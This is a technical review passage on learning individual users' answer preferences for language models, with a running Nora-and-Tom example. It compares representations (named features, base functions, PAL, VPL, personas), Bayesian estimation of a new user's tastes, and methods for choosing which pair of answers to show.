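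The first part is a weight on brevity. The second part favours moderate answers and is the same for every user, just as Nora and Tom both had a weight of 0.5 on avoiding extremes. An ideal point therefore needs only one number here, while PReF used two. But it can't describe someone who likes both very short and very long answers and dislikes medium ones.

The space has many dimensions in practice, so PAL doesn't fit the ideal point directly. It learns a few prototypes p from all users, and makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of them:

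ideal point = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1

PAL trains the network and the prototypes once, then fits the K weights for each user. A user who hasn't made any picks can start with the average weights of earlier users. In a second version, each prototype is a function of the question, so a user's ideal point can differ between questions. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of a weighted sum of base functions. Ideal points are suitable when users prefer a certain amount of a quality, such as length or formality, and a few typical users can represent the population.

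### Encoding past picks as a vector

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from 2024, doesn't fit anything for a new user. An encoder, which is a network trained on many users' histories, reads the user's picks and returns a vector. A second network uses the vector to compute utility:

utility = R(question and answer, encoder(past picks))

During training, VPL adds noise to the vector so that the second network learns to handle vectors it wasn't trained on. Utility doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so in principle the vector could represent a taste for short answers except when the question is about code.

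However, the system can't correct the encoder when a user's picks contradict it. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's vectors changed little and its accuracy hardly improved as new users supplied more picks. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that VPL's accuracy stayed at 80% between 10 and 20 picks.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with base functions in a method called VRF. The encoder estimates the user's tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. VRF compares both with a learned profile for each base function and gives more weight to the functions whose profiles are closest. The profiles let a user with only a few picks benefit from patterns across the population.

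Encoders are also fast. In Lee and colleagues' test, working out a new user's tastes took 0.2 milliseconds with VPL and 0.6 with VRF, compared with 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF, not counting the time to process the user's choices. For a million users, that adds up to as much as 10 minutes with the encoders and about 30 hours with the other methods. The difference matters if a developer has to recompute everyone's tastes after changing the model, but a single user won't notice a tenth of a second.

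### A persona in words

A system can also describe the user in ordinary language. SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model explain a user's picks, checks the explanations against other picks by the same user, and writes a persona from the explanations that fit. Nora's persona might read "prefers brief, direct answers, but wants full steps when fixing something". A language model then uses the persona to judge which of two answers she would prefer.

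This method can work with existing language models and needs no picks from other users, since the models already contain much general knowledge about what people like. It suits a new service, or one where users should be able to see and edit what it has inferred. The persona can also contain conditions, unlike a short list of weights. But a readable persona can still be wrong, and Nora may agree with a flattering description that predicts her picks badly.

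So far the measured gains are small. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested SynthesizeMe on PRISM with two language models as judges. The judges predicted 56% of users' picks without a persona and 57% to 58% with one. On Arena votes the gain was less than 1 point, well within the margin of error.

Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy on questions that resembled a user's earlier ones with accuracy on questions that didn't. On the unfamiliar questions, SynthesizeMe and another method that writes personas lost 14 to 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' own method matches each past pick to one of a set of shared numerical profiles, then considers those profiles together with the current question. It lost only 4 points. A persona may therefore describe what Nora wanted in the conversations it came from, rather than what she wants in general.

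### Why the training users need to differ

Base functions, prototypes and encoders are all learned from other users' picks, so they can only cover tastes that those picks reveal. Suppose that everyone in the training data has Nora's taste vector, (1, 0.5). Their picks depend only on the total φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, so the system can't learn the two functions separately. It could score the short answer 1.5 too low on φ₁ and 3 too high on φ₂, and the errors would cancel for Nora. For Tom, whose taste vector is (−1, 0.5), the same errors add up. They raise his predicted utility for the short answer from −1 to 2, above the long answer's 1, so the system gives him the answer he likes least. If Tom had been in the training data, his picks would have exposed the mistake.

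*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalises this idea as the condition that users' taste vectors vary in every direction where an error in the base functions could change which answer is best. It is enough for the average of λλᵀ over users to have full rank, which requires at least as many users as base functions. Kang proves that when the condition holds, a system that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded regret, meaning that its total regret stays below some fixed limit however long it runs.

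Kang also argues that the condition is necessary, because without it regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. At that rate, the total after a million interactions would be about twice the total after a thousand. This half of the result is less convincing, because the proof relies on two possible sets of tastes that predict almost the same picks but have different best answers. Kang assumes elsewhere that each user's best answer leads the next best by a fixed margin and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, which together appear to rule such cases out. Kang's bound for learning from a fixed dataset doesn't use the diversity condition.

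The evidence from simulation is also one-sided. In Kang's main simulation, ten users with varied tastes took part in 400,000 rounds, and regret levelled off early, as the theory predicts, but there was no comparison group with similar tastes. The theory covers only a fixed group of users who all supply picks. For people who join later, the example of Nora and Tom is a better reason to want variety. A developer collecting training data may gain more from finding people with different tastes than from asking similar people for more picks.

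### Comparing the options

Published tests disagree about which representation predicts best. Three papers report accuracy on PRISM for users who weren't in the training data:

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 61.0% | 60.2% | 57.1% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% | not tested |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% | 51.7% |
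| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | not tested | 57.1% |
| The paper's own new method | LoRe, as above | 61.6% | 58.5% |

Each paper's method scores highest in its own test. LoRe beats the single model by 10 points in the paper that introduced it, but scores below it in the other two. The papers use different underlying models, which may explain part of this. But the single model does about equally well in the first two papers, so a better underlying model can't be the whole reason for LoRe's 71%. A 10-point gain from fewer than four picks per user is also surprisingly large. No other gain over the single model is more than 1.5 points.

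The results look better when users make more picks. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, where each training user made at least 100 picks, LoRe beat the single model on new users in both papers that tested it. With 100 picks per training user, it led by 6 points in Bose and colleagues' paper and by 2 in Lee and colleagues' paper.

None of these accuracy figures shows how well a representation handles someone who wants different things from different questions. Base functions read the question, so "detail" can mean one thing for a recipe and another for a proof, but the user's weights on the functions stay the same. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, let the weights depend on the question. Their reward model has several components, called experts, and a small network that decides how much each one counts:

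utility = sum over experts of (weight for this question × expert's score)

In ordinary training, the network used nearly equal weights for every question, and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added penalties for relying on many experts at once and for experts being too similar. On questions from four subject areas, the experts then specialised in recognisable topics such as cooking and fiction, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. To personalise the model, they retrained only the small network on 50 examples, which raised accuracy on another dataset by 26 points, compared with 10 points without the penalties. Most users will make fewer than 50 choices, and a label such as "cooking" identifies an expert's topic but not what the user wants from answers on that topic.

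| Representation | Data needed | Can the user read it? | Can it follow the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | A few picks if the list is short; other users' votes help | Yes | Only through combinations the developer adds |
| Base functions (PReF, LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling) | About 5 to 20 picks, and many other users' picks | Only through labels that someone adds later | Partly: the functions read the question, but the weights are fixed |
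| Ideal point (PAL) | A few picks, and many other users' picks | Partly, through answers close to the ideal point | Yes, in the version whose prototypes depend on the question |
| Encoded vector (VPL) | A few picks, and many other users' histories; further picks add little | No | Yes in principle, if the training data show how |
| Written persona (SynthesizeMe) | A few picks and a capable language model | Yes, and they can edit it | Yes if it states conditions, but accuracy falls on unfamiliar questions |

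A developer with few users and few picks from each has little reason to start with anything more complicated than named features. Learned representations have not reliably done better at that scale, and named features make it easier to see why the system gave Nora the wrong answer. Once many varied users have each made dozens of picks, base functions become more attractive because they can capture tastes that the developer didn't think to list.

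## Estimating a new user's tastes from their choices

Whether the features are named or learned, the system has to estimate a new user's weights from a handful of choices, which aren't enough to determine the weights on their own. Information about how tastes vary across the population helps because it shows which of the weights that could explain those choices are most common.

*Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) used this idea to study how households choose an electricity supplier. Revelt and Train estimated the distribution of tastes from all the customers' choices, then estimated each customer's tastes from that distribution and the customer's own choices. Fradkin and colleagues take the same two steps for chatbot users, using Arena votes to estimate the distribution of tastes in the population.

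### Combining the population with the user's picks

The population's distribution of tastes is the prior, meaning the system's belief about a user before they pick anything. The Bradley-Terry model gives the likelihood, which is the probability of each pick for a user with given tastes. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the belief after the picks:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of pick 1 × probability of pick 2 × …

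The most probable tastes under the posterior are its mode, and finding them is easier after taking logarithms. The product becomes a sum, and a bell-shaped prior becomes a penalty on the square of the user's deviation from the average. For a single taste, the system looks for the deviation that maximises

sum over picks of log(probability of the pick) − deviation² / (2 × spread²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of that taste across users. With several tastes, each has its own penalty. Every term curves downwards, so there is only one peak, and the search can't get stuck on a lesser one.

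Take the Arena estimates for tables, an average weight of 0.16 logits and a spread of 0.78. Before any picks, the system expects a new user to choose the answer with a table 54% of the time, all else equal. The user then sees three such pairs and picks the answer without a table each time. At the peak of the expression above,

deviation = −0.78² × 3 × (predicted chance of picking the table)

A deviation of −0.68 satisfies this. The user's weight on tables is then 0.16 − 0.68 = −0.52 logits, which implies a 37% chance of picking the table. With that probability, 0.61 × 3 × 0.37 = 0.68, which matches the size of the deviation.

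| Picks against a table, in a row | Estimated deviation (logits) | Estimated weight on tables (logits) | Predicted chance of picking the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 1 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.68 | −0.52 | 37% |
| 10 | −1.38 | −1.22 | 23% |
| 30 | −2.17 | −2.01 | 12% |

Without the penalty, the estimated chance that the user picks a table would fall to zero after the first pick. A weight of −2 fits three picks against tables better than −1 does, and −10 fits better still, so no finite weight is best. The penalty prevents this because almost nobody has a weight of −10, while a user with exactly average tastes would make the same three picks about 10% of the time. Later picks also move the estimate less, because the estimate already makes them likely.

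The mode doesn't show how much doubt remains. A Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the posterior's peak, gives a standard deviation of 0.65 logits after the three picks, not much below the original 0.78. There is still about a one in five chance that this user likes tables.

Uncertainty about a user's tastes matters less for choosing an answer than for predicting how likely a pick is. Utility is a weighted sum, so an answer's expected utility is just its utility at the user's average estimated tastes. But a system that ignores the uncertainty when predicting picks will be overconfident. Lee and colleagues' method, VRF, shrinks the predicted gap between two answers when the base functions it relies on for that user disagree about the pair. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for a single reward model. But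 on Reddit summaries with 150 training picks per user, it was no better calibrated than the single model.

### Which difference explains the pick

The prior also determines how the system divides credit for a pick among the possible reasons for it. Nora picks a plain answer over one that has a table and is one standard deviation longer. Her estimated weight on tables falls by 0.33 logits, and her estimated weight on length falls by 0.05. Each estimate moves in proportion to the variance of that taste in the population, which is far larger for tables than for length.

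That is a sensible guess for most people but wrong for Nora, who dislikes long answers. In the Arena estimates, the average weight on an extra standard deviation of length is 0.39 logits, with a spread of only 0.30. If a new user's pairs differ only in length, and by that much, the user has to pick the shorter answer nine times in a row before the system predicts that they will prefer it, compared with one pick if the pairs differ only in tables.

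Part of the delay comes from the bell shape of the prior. Under these estimates, only about one user in half a million prefers the shorter answer by a full logit. In the earlier simplified population, where 9% of people favour short answers by 1 logit, three short picks would be enough to make it more likely than not that a user belongs to that group. With a prior fitted to the average and the spread, it can therefore take longer to identify users from a small group with strong tastes, even when both figures are right.

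### Using "both bad" picks

Arena users can also reject both answers. Fradkin and colleagues treat rejection as a third option with its own utility. If that utility is zero, then

P(user rejects both) = 1 / (1 + exp(utility of A) + exp(utility of B))

Letting users reject both answers allows a system to learn about a taste even when the two answers don't differ on it. Suppose both answers contain a table. The table adds the same amount to the value of each, so only a rejection of both gives information about the user's taste for tables. If each answer is worth 1 logit more than rejection to an average user, that user rejects both 16% of the time. Someone who values tables 1 logit less rejects both 33% of the time, so a rejection roughly doubles the odds that the user is the second kind of person.

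The value of rejecting varies with the prompt, because users reject answers to some questions more readily whatever the answers look like, but it is the same for every user. If Nora is hard to please, the system will therefore wrongly attribute her rejections to features the rejected answers shared, such as tables or errors. A separate weight for each user's general readiness to reject would fix this, but the system would have to estimate one more number per user.

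### How quickly the estimates become useful

Fradkin and colleagues used this update in their simulation of 200 users. Each comparison paired the current best model for the user with another chosen at random. After each pick or rejection, the system re-estimated sixteen tastes for style and model attributes.

The system had to handle the weight on accuracy separately, because 16% of users give accuracy no weight and a bell curve can't represent that. It used eleven types instead, one with zero weight and ten with increasing positive weights. It found the best-fitting tastes for each type, then averaged them according to how probable each type was given the user's choices.

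The user's earlier picks influenced which answers came next, so the pairs were not a random sample, but this doesn't bias the update. The system chooses each pair using only the earlier picks and a random draw, both of which it has on record, so the choice of pair carries no further information about the user's tastes.

The evaluation used 800 other prompts. Choosing among ten answers by the average user's tastes scores 0%, and choosing by the user's true tastes scores 100%. Tastes estimated from ten picks scored 29%, and those estimated from 40 picks scored 58%, so the first ten picks raised the score as much as the next thirty. With 40 picks, the win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60%. On the full set of prompts, the difference between 0% and 100% is 0.56 logits, so 40 picks gained roughly a third of a logit.

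The estimates were still rough. In a related simulation with randomly paired models, the correlation between estimated and true tastes, averaged over the tastes, was 0.23 after ten picks and 0.39 after 40. These averages overstate the problem, because they include tastes that hardly vary between users, such as the taste for positive tone. Rare features are a bigger problem. At Arena's rates, ten random pairs contain on average less than one answer with a link, and users disagree most about links.

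The penalty also keeps estimates closer to the average than users' real tastes are, so a cautious system of this kind mostly errs by personalising too little. When the system turned each large deviation from the average into a written instruction for the model, estimates from 40 picks produced an average of 2.0 instructions per user, while the true tastes produced 3.0.

Real users' tastes would probably be harder to estimate. The simulation drew its users from the same distribution it used as the prior, so the prior was exactly right, and each user's tastes stayed fixed. If real tastes shift from day to day, three choices against tables should change the estimate less than they did above.

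### A prior without other users' data

A developer with no votes from other users can still use Bayes' rule with a neutral prior. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16 to 29 versions of a model, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. For each user, it blends the versions' parameters in proportions that match the user's weights on those measures. The prior gives every measure the same expected weight, so a user who has made no choices gets an equal blend.

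With 100 picks from each simulated user, the personalised blend beat the equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons on summaries of radiology reports, 77% on image captions and 64% on short stories. It did worse against maximum likelihood, which fits the same choice model without a prior. There it won only 28% of comparisons on radiology summaries, 45% on captions and 43% on stories. (Maximum likelihood doesn't run off to infinity here, because the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.)

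With up to 100 picks, the prior made the estimated weights vary less from one sample of a user's picks to another than they did under maximum likelihood. But it also probably pulled the weights too close to the average, which would explain the losses. An equal blend is a poor guess for someone who cares about only a few measures.

Shen and colleagues' simulations also show that a short history can reveal little about a user's tastes when there are this many weights. After 10 and 25 picks, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 89% of the time, so they were well calibrated. But intervals computed from the prior alone had similar coverage and widths, so the picks had done little to reduce the uncertainty.

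### Building the prior from earlier users

Puech and colleagues' method, CODuel, starts without data and builds its prior as users arrive. In their tutoring test, 350 simulated students arrive one after another, with 24 questions each. The test's six teaching styles are rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, analogies, a short cheat sheet and numbered steps. A language model plays each student from a written profile, and its picks agree with those of two human readers about as often as the readers agree with each other.

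A student's taste vector has seven weights, six for the styles and one for a score of how well each style suits the question. Another model produces this score from the question alone. A student who generally likes proofs can therefore still get numbered steps for a calculation. CODuel also uses finished sessions to correct the score for all students, which brings a small improvement.

The first student gets a wide bell curve centred on zero, because nothing is known about anyone. After each session, CODuel fits a mixture to all the finished sessions:

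prior = λ × wide bell curve + (1 − λ) × weighted sum of group bell curves

Each group has its own average tastes and spread. To fit them, CODuel alternates between estimating how likely each past student is to belong to each group and refitting each group to the picks of its likely members. It adds a group, up to a total of 16, when the wide curve fits some student's session better than any existing group does, and it removes groups that few students fit.

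After n sessions, the wide curve's share, λ, is at least 20/(20 + n). This minimum is half after 20 sessions and 5% when the last student arrives, so there is always room for a student unlike any before.

When a new student makes a pick, CODuel updates the estimated tastes within each group and reweights the groups by how well each one predicted the pick. Knowing which groups exist makes each pick much more informative than it would be alone. Suppose earlier sessions have produced two equally common groups, one with Nora's tastes and one with Tom's, and a new student picks a short answer over a long one. That pick had an 88% chance in Nora's group and a 12% chance in Tom's, so the probability that the student belongs in Nora's group rises from 50% to 88%. A second short pick raises it to 98%.

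Groups learned from past students can also mislead, so CODuel has a gate that decides whether to use them. Alongside the estimate that starts from the mixture, it keeps a second one that uses only the current student's picks and the wide curve. Before each pick, both estimates give a probability for it. A finished session then contributes

evidence = sum over picks of log(probability from the mixture / probability from the student's picks alone)

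If the mixture gave a pick 60% and the other estimate gave it 50%, that pick adds log(1.2), or 0.18. The gate opens once at least eight sessions are complete and the average evidence is more than half a standard error above zero. It closes if the average drops below that threshold. While it is closed, the student's own picks alone determine which answers appear. The threshold is deliberately low because a good system often shows two answers of similar quality, and picks between those are hard for any method to predict.

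### How much sharing helped

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on the same three sets of students as RUCB, the pooled method. One set has eight hand-written profiles, one has 350 students with different combinations of traits, and one has 350 such students who each also have two quirks, such as disliking numbered lists. They hadn't used any of these students to design CODuel. The score is again the share of random pairs' avoidable (excess) regret that a method removes.

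| What the system uses | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own picks only | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| A prior centred on the average earlier student (HierTS) | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| The student's best taste vector, found in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Most of CODuel's advantage over learning each student alone comes from the learned population. Removing the population while keeping the corrected score raised excess regret by 29% to 31%. CODuel's rule for picking pairs, which also considers what a pick would reveal, made little difference on average.

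These totals include the early students, for whom CODuel had few or no earlier students to learn from. Its excess regret was 14% to 16% lower than that of learning each student alone in the first quarter of arrivals, and 27% to 31% lower in the last quarter. Sharing could start after eight students, or 192 picks, but reaching the larger reduction took thousands of picks. A service with a few dozen users is therefore unlikely to get the full benefit.

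The benefit also varied by profile. Among the eight hand-written profiles, CODuel removed 61% of the excess regret for a humanities graduate who learns by being asked questions, but only 29% for a student retaking the course. CoLSTIM, a comparison method that learns each student separately, removed 45% and 25% for the same two profiles. CODuel removed more than CoLSTIM for all eight.

In a purely numerical simulator, CODuel's gain depended on how users' tastes were distributed. With two types of user, it removed 76% to 85% of the excess regret that remained when each user's tastes were learned separately. With eight types, it removed 33% to 64%, depending on how different the types were and how consistently users chose. When tastes were scattered around a single average, it removed 24% to 28%. Real populations may be closer to this last case, as the Arena model assumes, and if so that lower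 range is the better guide.

### How an average user can mislead

HierTS learns the average taste vector of earlier students and uses it as the starting estimate for each new student. This helped on the two sets with combined traits, but on the eight profiles it did worse than ignoring earlier students. So did a similar method, Meta-TS, which also scored 23%. Puech and colleagues suggest that both methods pull their estimates towards an average that fits these students poorly. The data are consistent with this, since tastes shared by everyone account for only 7% of the variation in how much these students like the styles, compared with 13% in the other two sets.

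Starting from the average user does little harm if the prior also reflects how far people are from that average. The average of Nora and Tom is a person with no preference about length, and neither of them is like that. If the prior is a bell curve centred there with a spread of 0.3 logits, then after Nora picks the short answer ten times in a row, the system still gives her only a 59% chance of picking it next time, when the true figure is 88%. With a spread of 2 logits around the same average, a single short pick raises the prediction to 74%.

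CODuel's own variants support this explanation more directly than the comparison with HierTS and Meta-TS, because those two methods also choose pairs differently, by acting on randomly drawn plausible tastes. Replacing CODuel's mixture with one tight group raised excess regret by 30% on the eight profiles and by 9% and 12% on the other two sets. Replacing it with a single bell curve whose spread CODuel learned in every direction raised excess regret by only 7% on the eight profiles and lowered it by about 2% on the other two sets.

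So the mixture itself may not be worth the trouble when users don't fall into a few clear groups. Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's mixture prior with a standard bell curve, fixed in advance with the same spread in every direction, and accuracy for new users fell by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points on three datasets. Because that bell curve wasn't learned from users, the drop mainly shows the value of learning the prior rather than the value of using a mixture. For a developer, one bell curve with a learned average and spread is a reasonable first version.

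### Testing whether the gate prevents harm

When users have nothing in common, sharing information between them should bring no benefit, and a good method should do no worse than learning each user's tastes separately. Puech and colleagues built two such cases as negative controls. In the numerical simulator, they drew each user's tastes independently from a wide bell curve with no groups and no favoured direction. In the tutoring data, they shuffled the style labels separately for each student, so that one student's liking for proofs could appear as another's liking for analogies.

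In the simulator, CODuel without its gate had 13% more excess regret than learning each user's tastes separately, because it found patterns in earlier users that didn't apply to later ones. With the gate, the difference was 0.3%, well within the noise. Every other method that shared information between users had 48% to 207% more excess regret than separate learning.

The shuffled tutoring data were a weaker test of the gate, because CODuel performed within 1% of learning each student alone, with or without the gate. On the three main sets of students, removing the gate made no clear difference on two and reduced excess regret by 1.5% on the third. The gate is best seen as a safeguard for populations in which sharing doesn't work, and it adds little regret in others.

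The gate averages its evidence over all finished sessions, so it opens or closes for everyone at once and doesn't protect individual students. If sharing helps most students, the gate stays open for Nora too, even if no earlier student was like her. The wide bell curve in the prior protects her, but after many students it has only a small share of the prior. She may need to make several picks before it outweighs the groups that describe everyone else.

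## Choosing which two answers to show

Each pick is more useful when the system learns from other users, and also when it chooses the pair well. A pick is informative when the two answers differ on something the system is unsure about. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) prints a pool of 20 answers that GPT-4o wrote for a user who asks what to cook for dinner. Nine of the first ten are chicken dishes, and two of those are the same creamy parmesan chicken, word for word. A system choosing from this pool can easily waste a question by showing two answers that barely differ.

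Suppose Nora asks this question. The system has already learned that she dislikes spicy food by 2 logits. It assigns equal probability to her preferring vegetarian dishes by 2 logits and to her preferring meat by 2 logits. The last column below gives the expected information from her pick about which she prefers, where 1 bit would remove all uncertainty.

| Pair shown | Chance she picks the first if she prefers vegetarian | Chance if she prefers meat | Information |
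|---|---|---|---|
| Creamy chicken and the same creamy chicken | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Vegetable risotto and spicy vegetable curry | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| Vegetable risotto and creamy chicken | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Spicy vegetable curry and creamy chicken | 50% | 2% | 0.26 bits |

If Nora likes meat, the two chicken dishes may be the best answers in the pool, but her choice between them would be random whatever her tastes are. The risotto and the curry are very different dishes, but the only relevant difference is spice, and the system already knows she dislikes it. The last pair does test her taste for meat, but if she picks the chicken, she may just be avoiding the chilli.

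A system that always shows its two highest-rated answers can therefore stop learning, because those two are often alike.

### Random pairs and the most uncertain pair

The simplest rule is to draw two answers at random. It needs no estimate of the user's tastes, and over many picks it covers every difference in the pool. But it wastes questions when the pool has many similar answers. In the dinner pool, 45 of the 190 possible pairs come from the first ten dishes, so Nora would be comparing two mild chicken or shrimp dishes almost a quarter of the time.

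PReF, the method that scores answers with a few learned base functions, looks for the pair it is most uncertain about. Let z be the list of differences between the two answers' scores. Then

uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H = βI + sum over past picks of p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability of the user's past choice, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. H records which differences the user has already judged. Each past pair adds to H in the direction in which its answers differed, and adds most when the user's choice was hard to predict. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the formula from the largest plausible error in the predicted gap between two answers.

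For example, take two base functions, brevity and formality, with β = 1. A pair that differs by 2 in brevity and a pair that differs by 2 in formality both have an uncertainty of 2. Nora sees the brevity pair and picks the short answer. The system now gives that pick a 74% chance, so the brevity entry of H rises from 1 to 1 + 0.19 × 4 = 1.77. The uncertainty about brevity falls to 2/√1.77 = 1.5, while the uncertainty about formality is still 2, so the next pair should differ in formality.

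PReF can generate new answers instead of picking them from an existing pool. It calculates the direction in which the user's tastes are most uncertain, then generates one answer that scores high in that direction and another that scores low. It also chooses the question. With simulated users, 15 picks from pairs chosen this way predicted tastes as well as more than 40 picks from random pairs.

### Testing the current best against its strongest rival

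Learning all of a user's tastes is more than a system needs if it only has to find one good dinner. Pădurean and colleagues' method, UserAlign, asks only about differences that could change which answer is best. It keeps a set of taste vectors that are still possible, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the taste vector that best fits the picks so far, and take the answer it rates highest.
2. Among all the other answers and all the possible taste vectors, find the combination in which another answer beats the current best by the most.
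3. If that lead is no more than a chosen threshold, stop and serve the current best.
4. Otherwise, show the two answers, and remove every taste vector that disagrees with the user's pick.

One example uses four dishes: a mild risotto, a mild chicken dish, a spicy vegetable curry and a spicy chicken dish. The taste vector has one weight for spicy and one for vegetarian, and its length can't exceed 3. The system starts with the risotto, and Nora picks it every time.

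| Rival to the risotto | Rival's largest possible lead | Possible tastes left after the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy chicken | 4.2 logits | 50% |
| Mild chicken | 2.1 logits | 37.5% |
| Spicy curry | 2.1 logits | 25% |

After three picks, no remaining taste vector puts any other dish ahead of the risotto, so the system stops. The picks don't establish whether Nora cares more about spice or meat, but that no longer matters for this choice. The first pick halves the set of possible tastes, but later picks can remove more or less than half. If Nora had preferred the mild chicken in the second comparison, that pick would have removed three quarters of the remaining tastes.

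Describing real answers takes more than two features. Pădurean and colleagues describe each text answer with 64 numbers from an existing language model and each image with 512. They tested UserAlign on users simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short descriptions. The win rates measure how often an answer was preferred to the one that GPT-4o, or its image model, gives with its randomness turned off.

| Task and size of pool | Threshold of 1 logit | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0 | 20 random pairs |
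|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner ideas (20) | 85% after 2 picks | 100% after 11 | 99% after 19 | 90% |
| Travel ideas (20) | 76% after 2 | 95% after 12 | 100% after 21 | 85% |
| Questions from an existing dataset (20) | 71% after 1 or 2 | 85% after 5 | 96% after 21 | 82% |
| Images of a game hero (40) | 65% after 8 | 86% after 34 | 95% after 49 | 77% |

The threshold lets a developer trade accuracy against the user's time, but zero is a poor setting. With 64 numbers per answer and only 20 answers, almost any ranking fits some taste vector. The system therefore can't rule out an answer until it has lost a comparison, so ruling out all but one takes about 19 picks. A plain knockout, in which the winner of each comparison is compared with the next answer, also takes 19 picks, or 39 for the images.

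A knockout is a useful comparison for shorter sessions too. After n picks, its winner is the best of n + 1 random answers. If the baseline is like any other answer in the pool, that winner should beat it about (n + 1)/(n + 2) of the time, which is 86% after 5 picks, 92% after 10 and 95% after 20. With a pool of 1,000 dinner ideas, UserAlign's win rates were 87%, 91% and 97%, compared with 72%, 76% and 83% for random pairs. Much of UserAlign's advantage over random pairs may come from keeping the winner and testing it again, rather than from its model of the user's tastes. Pădurean and colleagues did not test a knockout.

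### UserAlign with 960 people

Pădurean and colleagues also ran the largest test of pair selection with real users, recruiting 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person got one question, about either food (with a pool of 20 answers) or concept art for a video game hero (with a pool of 40 images). Half played a character from a short description, and the other half followed their own tastes.

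Half of the participants saw pairs that UserAlign chose, and the other half saw random pairs. Everyone made a fixed number of picks, 10 for food and 20 for images, so the study did not use the stopping test. Each person then compared three answers with the baseline: the method's final choice, its choice halfway through, and a random answer from the pool. Participants didn't know which method chose their pairs. They earned $1.80 for a session of about seven and a half minutes.

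| Win rate against the baseline | Food, 5 picks | Food, 10 picks | Images, 10 picks | Images, 20 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, playing a character | 82.5% | 89.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Random pairs, playing a character | 71.7% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 81.5% |
| UserAlign, own tastes | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Random pairs, own tastes | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |

A random answer from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so both UserAlign and random pairs helped a lot. UserAlign did better than random pairs in all eight comparisons, but each method had only about 120 people per group, so the individual differences are uncertain. Among people choosing food by their own tastes, UserAlign led 86% to 77% after ten picks, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 19 points. Averaged over the four groups at the end of the session, its lead was 8 points, with an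 interval of roughly 3 to 13, so the overall advantage is probably real.

The study may overstate how much people liked the final answer. UserAlign keeps showing its current best answer, so many participants had probably picked the final answer several times before they compared it with the baseline, and some may have picked it again to be consistent. The final answer was less likely to be familiar with random pairs.

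Ten picks is also a lot of work to get one dinner idea. UserAlign starts over with every question, although Pădurean and colleagues suggest using picks from earlier questions to shorten later sessions.

### When users make mistakes

UserAlign's fast elimination depends on the assumption that users never pick the answer they like less. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption for short sessions on one task, where people usually have clear and stable preferences. It is reasonable for a vegetarian choosing between risotto and steak, but much less so for the style of a chatbot's answers, where most preferences are slight. A user who picks the answer they prefer 88% of the time has only a 28% chance of making ten picks without a mistake.

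One mistaken pick can permanently rule out the right answer. If Nora picks the spicy chicken over the risotto by accident, UserAlign deletes every taste vector that ranks the risotto higher. The risotto can't win after that unless her later picks contradict each other so badly that no taste vector fits them all. UserAlign then uses the single taste vector that fits best. No rival has a lead under that vector, so the stopping test passes immediately and the system serves an answer, even though the contradictory picks suggest it should ask more questions.

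Many mistakes never cause a contradiction, because when there are more features than answers, some taste vector fits almost any set of picks, unless the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But people make most of their mistakes between answers they like almost equally, and those mistakes do little harm. Consistent with this, UserAlign's lead in the study was larger when people played a clearly described character than when they followed their own tastes, although the difference is within the margin of error.

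Pădurean and colleagues also tested a version that allows for mistakes. It keeps every taste vector that fits the picks nearly as well as the best one, with an allowance large enough to keep the user's true tastes in the set with 95% probability. This version was far too cautious. With 64 features, the allowance after 199 picks is about 1,060 units of log-likelihood, but the worst possible vector is only about 600 units worse than the best, so the picks can't rule out any vector. In the dinner task, this version reached a win rate of 85% after 199 picks, which UserAlign reached after two.

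A compromise is to make a taste less likely when a pick contradicts it, without ruling it out. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, do this with a method called AMPLe. It describes a user by weights on a few known qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. After each pick, it updates the probability of each possible set of weights:

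new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − γ) if the weights agree with the pick, or × γ if they don't

With γ = 0.2, a pick that splits the possibilities evenly changes the odds from 50:50 to 80:20. If the pick was a mistake, one correct pick on the same point brings the odds back to 50:50. Setting γ to 0 would remove the contradicted weights completely, as UserAlign does.

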